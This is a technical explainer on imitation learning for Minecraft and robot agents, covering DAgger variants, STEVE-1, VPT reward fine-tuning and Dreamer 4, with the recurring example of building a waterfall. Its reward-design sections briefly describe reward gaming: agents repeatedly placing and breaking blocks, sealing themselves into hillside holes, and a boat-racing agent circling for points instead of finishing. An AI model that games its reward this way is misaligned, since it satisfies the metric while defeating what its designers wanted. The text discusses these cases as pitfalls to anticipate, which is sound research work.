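Noticing an omission takes more judgment than noticing danger. A driver can see when to take over from a car drifting towards a parked vehicle, but an agent walking past a good ledge looks competent. By the time the person decides that it isn't going to pour the water, it may have left the ledge. Some robot methods discard the moments before a takeover, because the policy was already failing and the person needed time to react. *Learning to Fold* gave the person's corrections the most weight in training and reduced the weight of the agent's actions to zero over the five seconds before each takeover. In the waterfall task, those five seconds may include the ledge, so relabelling them would be better than discarding them.

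An abrupt switch of control can also contaminate the data with movements the person never intended, as *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) warns. On that paper's robot, people instead push on a handle to adjust the policy's actions while it keeps running. A Minecraft player can't adjust key presses by degrees, because a key is either pressed or not, but the recorder could leave out the first few steps after a switch.

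*Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation* (2022) tried takeovers on a Minecraft agent and compared it with plain cloning and two DAgger agents. Average performance improved, but the paper warns of "a gigantic work of correction" for slow progress, which might make the method impractical for anything but simple tasks. It also objects to using an expert program in DAgger, because a program that could already do the task would make the new agent unnecessary.

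### Letting the agent ask for help

A person who may have to take over at any time can't do anything else, so other methods use software to determine when the expert is needed. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) trains several networks on the same data and defines *doubt* as how much their actions differ. The agent acts only if doubt is low and its action is close to the expert's. Otherwise the expert acts.

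Menda and colleagues compared the two conditions in simulation, using programs as experts. On a running robot, limiting the agent's doubt produced better policies than limiting its disagreement with the expert, for the same drop in performance during data collection. In a simpler test with a pendulum, disagreement was a poor guide because the untrained agent sometimes matched the expert by chance in dangerous situations. *CubeDAgger* (2025) notes that this method needs an expert action at every time step. A program can easily supply these actions, but requiring them from a person defeats the method's purpose.

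Checking where the networks disagree wouldn't be enough to find the missing waterfall. If they have all learned to walk across hillsides and almost never pour water, they will all predict walking, even on a good ledge. Disagreement helps identify unfamiliar situations, such as a half-built wall with a hole in it, but in a familiar place every network can be confident and still omit the same action. Comparing the agent's action with the expert's would reveal the omission, but only if the expert were already watching.

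*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of *risk*, which is high when the agent seems unlikely to finish the task from where it is. The agent asks for help when either doubt or risk is high. The user sets how often it should ask, and the software chooses the thresholds to match. The researchers tested it on a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg, starting from 30 demonstrations. The interactive methods had 10,000 steps of practice, and cloning received extra demonstration steps roughly equal to the average help the other methods used.

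| Method | When the person acts | Human actions per successful training episode | Successes in 100 attempts without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Only in demonstrations | None | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | Estimated disagreement with the expert is high | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | As above, with longer interventions | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | The person decides | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Doubt or risk is high | 43.6 | 73 |

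Most of the interactive methods clearly beat the extra demonstrations, but SafeDAgger didn't, so the timing of the help matters a lot. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret because ThriftyDAgger used more than twice as many human actions per episode. Removing either the doubt test or the risk test reduced its successes to 49.

The team also had a surgical robot thread a cable around four pegs, using 64 by 64 pixel pictures like those the BASALT agents received. Out of 15 attempts, the cloned policy succeeded in none, HG-DAgger in 10 and ThriftyDAgger in 12. The difference between the two interactive methods could easily be chance.

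Fewer interruptions matter most when one person looks after several agents. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of times the person has to step in, $L$ is the delay from switching and $I$ is the number of actions they take each time. If a Minecraft player needs five seconds to get their bearings and three seconds to pour, most of the burden comes from switching. In a study with ten people supervising three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger's robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, where people had to watch all three at once.

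A waterfall agent would need a success signal before it could estimate risk. A person could record after each rollout whether there was a waterfall, but if the agent never makes one, its chance of success is near zero everywhere. There would then be no good basis for requesting help on a ledge instead of in a valley. A person would probably have to mark the first few omissions by hand before the software could request help automatically.

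### Corrections against new demonstrations

Recent robot studies mostly support spending time on corrections. *AutoIntervene* (2026) compares them with extra full demonstrations on seven tasks. After two rounds, its method raised average success by 49.1 percentage points over the initial policy. It outperformed the extra demonstrations while adding about 74 per cent less recorded time. It also outperformed corrections in which the operator decided when to return control, perhaps because operators tend to keep control after the policy could manage by itself. However, recorded time excludes time spent watching, which would be a large part of the work for someone waiting for an agent to reach a ledge.

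Going back before correcting seems to help too. In *RaC* (2025), the person returns the robot to a situation where it had been doing well and then shows it how to continue. On three long two-handed tasks (hanging a shirt, sealing a lid and packing a takeaway box), this led to higher success rates than full demonstrations or HG-DAgger-style corrections, and success rose faster as data were added. A Minecraft builder could do the same by removing the crooked blocks before continuing the wall.

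Results depend on when the human takes control, even when the amount of human control is the same. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) uses a policy with several specialised parts and measures how uncertain the policy is about which part to use. Some uncertainty is normal when a robot moves from one phase of a task to the next, so the method waits and triggers a request for help only if the uncertainty doesn't fit such a change. On two tasks, its success rates were 22 and 26 points higher than those of a method that used the same signal without allowing for the phases. An agent building a house changes phase when it finishes the walls, so a request for help at that point might be a false alarm.

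Training on corrections made after a mistake can teach a policy to make recoveries when nothing has gone wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), policies trained on these late corrections made such unnecessary recoveries 214 times in 120 successful episodes, while those trained on earlier corrections made 21. A Minecraft agent that mostly saw people repairing walls might similarly start breaking good blocks, so the data should include plenty of walls that need no repair.

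The benefit of each further correction also shrinks. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) uses human interventions to guide a policy's choices without retraining it. Average success over four tasks rose from 69 per cent without interventions to 78.5 per cent with ten intervention episodes per task, and to 90.5 per cent with 50. The last ten episodes added only 1.5 points. These robots already succeeded in most attempts, so an agent that has never finished a roof may need many more corrections before it first succeeds.

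The person's actions aren't always better than the agent's. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and checked their corrections against a reference measure of how good each action was. The human action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. Every participant was also less efficient, relative to the shortest way to do the task, when intervening than when demonstrating. People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, so they often started from awkward positions. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections as guidance the policy can depart from. A waterfall team could have two people mark the same rollouts and give less weight to ledges they disagree on.

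An agent that has learned from some corrections can help label its old rollouts. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) uses later policies to suggest new actions for situations that earlier ones reached, and accepts only some of the suggestions. For the waterfall, a policy that has learned to recognise a good ledge could go back through the first round and mark ledges that the human viewer overlooked. It could also repeat its mistakes across thousands of frames, so a person would still need to check a sample of the labels before the next round of training.

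## Adding a goal or a reward

Relabelling, new recordings and extra weights all change the examples that a policy copies. The training loss still has no term for whether there is a waterfall at the end. A team can supply that information by telling the policy which sub-task to do now, or by rewarding it for the result.

### Telling the policy what to do now

Take the invented recordings again, in which the player pours at one step in 3,000. Suppose someone attaches the instruction "pour" to the 60 steps that end with the pour, and other instructions, such as "climb", to the rest. The policy receives the instruction as an extra input. If $g$ stands for the instruction "pour", Bayes' rule gives the share of pours among the steps that carry it:

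$$P(\text{pour}\mid g)=\frac{P(g\mid \text{pour})\,P(\text{pour})}{P(g)}=\frac{1\times \frac{1}{3000}}{\frac{60}{3000}}=\frac{1}{60}$$

Pours are 50 times as common under this instruction as in the whole dataset, although nobody has recorded anything new. A policy that learns only this higher frequency and ignores the picture has a loss of 5.1 nats per episode instead of 9.0. If it samples its actions and the instruction stays on for ten seconds, it has a 97 per cent chance of pouring.

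A model given the instruction "pour" pours wherever it is standing. Whoever labelled the recordings knew what the player was about to do, but during play a person or a program has to decide that the model has reached the right ledge and change the instruction from "climb" to "pour". Making this decision outside the model can still be worthwhile, because recognising a ledge is easier than controlling the mouse.

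In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) measured how much instructions help. They cloned two policies from the same selection of recordings by OpenAI's paid players, and gave only one policy the current task as an input. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, the policy without instructions made a wooden pickaxe 33.8 per cent of the time and a stone pickaxe 8.8 per cent of the time. With instructions, the figures were 86.5 and 53.8 per cent.

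The instructions came from a fixed list of 25, which began with 10 logs and 20 planks and ended with diamonds. The list also set the order of the sub-tasks, much as the hand-written stages did for KAIROS, so the labels alone don't account for the whole gain.

### STEVE-1

Labelling every step by hand would be slow. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, let the recordings supply most of the labels:

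1. Software picks moments in a recording at random, 15 to 200 steps apart.
2. MineCLIP, a network trained to match Minecraft clips with text, converts the 16 frames up to each chosen moment into a list of numbers. This list is the goal.
3. Every step gets the next chosen moment as its goal. Whatever the player did is then a correct example of how to reach that goal, a trick known as *hindsight relabelling*.
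4. Ordinary cloning fine-tunes VPT on these steps, with the goal as an extra input.

The data came to 54 million frames, about a month of play, partly from people and partly from VPT agents. To let users type instructions, the team trained a second network to turn text into goals, starting from 2,000 short clips that people had described. The computing cost $60.

STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as a VPT agent with no instructions. The dirt figure exaggerates STEVE-1's advantage because the VPT agent had not been told to dig. An earlier version of VPT that accepted text is a fairer comparison. STEVE-1 collected 3.3 times as much dirt and 4.4 times as much wood as that agent, even though STEVE-1's episodes were half as long.

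Baker and colleagues made that earlier version by fine-tuning VPT on captions of players' spoken commentary. The sentence "I'm going to collect seeds" made the agent collect more seeds, but when they watched the videos, they saw no convincing effect from "I'm going to make a house".

A policy can learn to use a goal and still mostly follow its old habits. STEVE-1 counters this with *classifier-free guidance*, which calculates the network's scores for each action with and without the goal and exaggerates the difference:

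$$\text{score}=(1+\lambda)\,\text{score}_{\text{goal}}-\lambda\,\text{score}_{\text{no goal}}$$

In the invented example, the policy gives pouring a probability of 1 in 60 with the instruction and 1 in 3,000 without it. Guidance raises the 1 in 60 to 46 per cent at $\lambda=1$ and to 98 per cent at $\lambda=2$, so even an agent that always takes the most likely action would pour. In the game, STEVE-1 collected 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt with guidance as without it. Values of $\lambda$ between about 5 and 7 worked best.

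Random goals would still favour common behaviour in waterfall recordings. If the gaps between goals are evenly spread, they average about 108 steps, so a 16-frame goal clip has about a one in seven chance of including the pour. Many other goals would show the finished waterfall, and an agent could reach those by walking up to a natural waterfall. When Lifshitz and colleagues showed STEVE-1 a clip of someone punching a cow, it made a similar mistake, sometimes punching whichever animal was nearest.

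STEVE-1 also struggled with tasks that have several stages. It almost always failed when asked directly for a tower or wooden planks. When it was asked for dirt first and then a tower, it succeeded half the time, and when it was asked for logs and then planks, it succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The tower is weak evidence about whether STEVE-1 could build a house, because VPT could already climb by jumping and placing blocks under its feet.

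Lifshitz and colleagues say that STEVE-1 cannot build a house. Its training goals were at most 200 steps away, and performance fell when they allowed gaps of up to 300 or 400 steps. The average house demonstration from 2022 lasted 7,820 steps, so a house would take at least 40 goals in a row. If the agent reached each goal 90 per cent of the time, it would finish 1.5 per cent of its houses, and someone would still have to choose the 40 goals.

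### Rewarding the agent for the result

In *reinforcement learning*, the agent plays the game, receives a reward for what it achieves, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to more reward than usual. A simple version changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$$

where $A_t$, the *advantage*, is how much more reward followed the action than the agent normally gets from that situation. Cloning uses the same sum with the demonstrator's actions and $A_t=1$ at every step. With a reward for waterfalls, the step with the pour could have a large $A_t$ and the steps spent wandering could have values near zero. The single step that decides the task would then no longer count for only one part in 3,000.

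Baker and colleagues trained VPT further in this way. The agent had ten minutes to get a diamond pickaxe, starting with nothing in a new world. It earned 1/8 of a point for each of its first eight logs, 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe, 8/3 for each diamond and 8 for each diamond pickaxe. Training ran for about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 22 years of play.

Early in training, an agent can forget skills that haven't yet earned it anything. To prevent this, the team added a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy $\pi_c$:

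$$\rho\sum_a \pi_c(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi_c(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}$$

The sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the new policy becomes less likely to do something the cloned one would do. The weight $\rho$ began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 per cent after each round of training, so the agent could depart further from the cloned policy as training went on.

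| Starting point | Penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | None | Almost no reward, and no reliable collection of logs |
| VPT | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but no iron ingots |
| VPT fine-tuned on early-game videos | Yes | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of episodes |
| VPT fine-tuned on early-game videos | None | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80 per cent of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20 per cent. People with the same objective made an iron pickaxe in 57 per cent and found diamonds in 15 per cent, but they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12 per cent of episodes.

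Reward training from random weights failed because breaking a log takes 60 consecutive steps of pressing the attack key. An agent that presses the key at random half the time would manage this only once in $2^{60}$ attempts. An agent trained first by behaviour cloning has already learned to hold the key down long enough when reward training begins.

Reinforcement learning can work without human demonstrations under easier conditions. Dreamer, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds from scratch with no human data. But it could read its list of items and craft with single commands, whereas VPT had to drag items with the mouse to craft.

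Training on the early-game videos let the agent get past iron ore and reach diamonds, although the house recordings had looked like the better preparation after cloning. In preliminary tests, the agent trained on the house recordings earned reward faster at first, but the early-game agent overtook it after about 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. People who have ten minutes to build a simple house probably don't smelt much iron, so their recordings would do little to teach that skill.

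### Practising inside a learned simulator

A robot can't practise for twenty-two years, as an agent in a game can. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's agent, Dreamer 4, never played Minecraft during training. It learned in three stages from 2,541 hours of gameplay recorded by OpenAI's paid players.

The team first trained a *world model*, a network that predicts the next frames of video from the previous frames and the player's actions. They then trained it to clone the players' actions for 20 labelled tasks, such as placing a crafting table, and to predict whether each task had just succeeded. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model and learned from the predicted rewards. Each practice run began from a moment in a recording, so the agent could practise smelting iron without first finding any.

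These are the percentages of hour-long episodes in which each agent obtained an item:

| Item | VPT, early-game | Cloning, no instructions | Cloning with instructions | World model, then cloning | Full Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
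| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The practice with rewards made almost no difference to the early items, which the cloned agent already got nearly every time. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Cloning on top of the world model instead of from scratch had already made a bigger improvement without any reward, raising the share of episodes that reached the iron pickaxe from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent.

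The diamond result rests on seven episodes out of 1,000. If the last stage had made no difference, the chance that all seven would have come from the full agent is 1 in 128, so the gain is probably real. But the success rate is far below the almost 20 per cent that VPT reached by practising in the actual game, in episodes a sixth as long.

Dreamer 4 also penalises leaving the cloned policy, but it swaps the two policies in VPT's formula, which matters for rare actions. Suppose the cloned policy gives pouring a probability of one in a million on some ledge and the new policy raises it to 50 per cent. Before weighting, VPT's penalty at that step is 0.7 nats and Dreamer 4's is 6.2. Hafner and colleagues chose theirs to keep the agent within reasonable behaviour, but it also makes it harder for the agent to adopt actions the cloned policy almost never takes.

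A learned simulator has particular trouble with buildings. People who played inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, including a wall of planks three blocks wide and three high. But the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, enough for four or five clicks at the pace of the 2022 house builders. A player who turned away from a half-built house for longer than that might turn back to a different one. In Oasis, an older simulator, large structures appeared by themselves after the player had placed a few blocks, so an agent practising there could be rewarded for a house it hadn't built.

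*Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) also combines cloning with rewards. It trains Minecraft agents with rewards for twelve events, from 1 point for a log to 30 for an iron pickaxe. Each event earns points only a limited number of times, so an agent can't keep adding to its score by chopping wood for the whole episode.

In robotics, *From Prior to Pro* (2026) fine-tunes cloned policies on tasks that signal success only at the end of an episode. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) changes the cloning stage to prepare for the reward stage. It reports that the resulting policy performs no worse than an ordinary cloned policy before reinforcement learning and much better afterwards, in simulation and on real robots. This fits the VPT results, where two cloned starting points led to very different results.

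### Why a house is harder to reward than a diamond

Minecraft keeps track of what an agent is carrying, so a program can reward a diamond as soon as it appears. It doesn't record whether the agent has built a house in the style of the village. A team could reward each block placed, but the agent might then place and break the same block repeatedly. If the team rewarded standing in an enclosed room, the agent could dig a hole in a hillside and seal itself in, or walk into a villager's house.

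Shah and colleagues give a well-known example of this problem from a boat-racing game, in which an agent went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

Even the reward for diamonds can encourage actions that make later steps harder. After making a wooden pickaxe, VPT could reach its next reward fastest by digging straight down for stone, but this left behind the crafting table it needed to make a stone pickaxe. Similarly, a building agent rewarded for finishing walls might close all four without leaving space for a door.

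Some buildings are easy to check. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), agents build things that have to perform a function, and a script tests the result, for instance by pressing a button and recording what happens. *MineCEraft* (2026) grades structures by fixed rules, using a log of the blocks that the agent placed and removed. Its agents are language models that build by writing code, so they don't have a cloned policy's problems with the mouse and keyboard, but the same grading could work for a cloned policy.

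For the village house, similar scripts could check for complete walls, a roof and an undamaged village. For the waterfall, a script could check that the agent emptied its bucket and that the water fell at least five blocks. These checks would be useful partial rewards, but people would still have to judge whether the house suits the village and whether the waterfall is beautiful.

### A reward model that learned the wrong lesson

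One way to use people's judgment is to train a *reward model*, a network that watches short clips and gives higher scores to those that people prefer. The agent then tries to raise its score. NotYourRL, the team that came third in the 2021 competition, tried this but ran out of time to collect human preferences. Shah and colleagues describe the rules it used to generate them automatically:

- A clip from a human demonstration beats a clip from the agent.
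- A clip from the agent beats a clip of random play.
- A later clip beats an earlier one, since players usually achieve the result near the end.

The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80 per cent accuracy on all four tasks. Training the agent on the model's scores produced no visible improvement, so the team submitted an agent trained only by imitation. They suspected that the preferences contained too little information about the tasks. Shah and colleagues think real human feedback would probably have helped.

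None of the rules mentions water. A network could follow the first two by detecting smooth camera movements, without being able to recognise a waterfall. The third could train it to give high scores to views of waterfalls, because these are common late in the demonstrations. An agent could then raise its score by finding a natural waterfall.

Accuracy over all pairs of clips has the same weakness as a loss averaged over all steps. If each clip lasted three seconds and came from a random point in the invented recordings, only about 4 per cent of pairs of human clips would include a pour. A reward model could misjudge all of those pairs and, if it judged the rest correctly, still be about 96 per cent accurate on human clips. A more informative test would use chosen pairs, such as a player pouring from a ledge and the same player walking past it.

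Human preferences are no guarantee either, since KAIROS used them in 2022 and still scored close to the cloned baseline.

### When there is nothing to reward

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows sometimes. If only waterfalls earn a reward and no episode produces one, every episode scores zero. Every $A_t$ is then zero, and the penalty just keeps the agent close to the cloned policy.

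Whether a behaviour is too rare depends on how many episodes a team can score. The hypothetical policy that pours with a probability of one in a million per step would pour in 0.3 per cent of its 3,000-step episodes. Over 1.3 million episodes, VPT's total, that is about 3,900 pours, which may be plenty if a program can recognise a good one. But if people have to judge the results, the competition's ten hours of feedback would cover only 240 episodes at normal speed, and there is a 49 per cent chance that none of them would contain a pour.

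Rewarding the agent only for a finished house is almost useless unless it can already build quite well. If a house needs 100 correct placements and the agent gets each right with a probability of 0.9, it completes about one house in 38,000 attempts. At 0.8, it completes about one in five billion. Rewarding each wall would help, because the agent would finish a first wall much more often than a whole house.

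Rewards along the way can also make a skill's overall frequency a poor guide to whether reinforcement learning can teach it. The early-game VPT agent in the Dreamer 4 comparison made no wooden pickaxe in 1,000 hours of play, but reinforcement learning took such an agent to diamonds. The earlier rewards led it to collect the materials, and once it had them, it presumably made a pickaxe often enough to learn from. Plain VPT got as far as having iron ore and a furnace, but no further. Baker and colleagues think its chance of smelting an ingot was too low even then.

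A team can measure how often the cloned waterfall agent pours before starting reward training. It could start the agent on a good ledge 300 times, with the bucket in its inventory, and let it sample its actions for ten seconds each time. If the agent never pours, its true rate of pouring is probably below 1 per cent per attempt. A program that scores millions of episodes might still find enough pours to train the agent, but a team relying on human judges would need to record some clips of pouring first.
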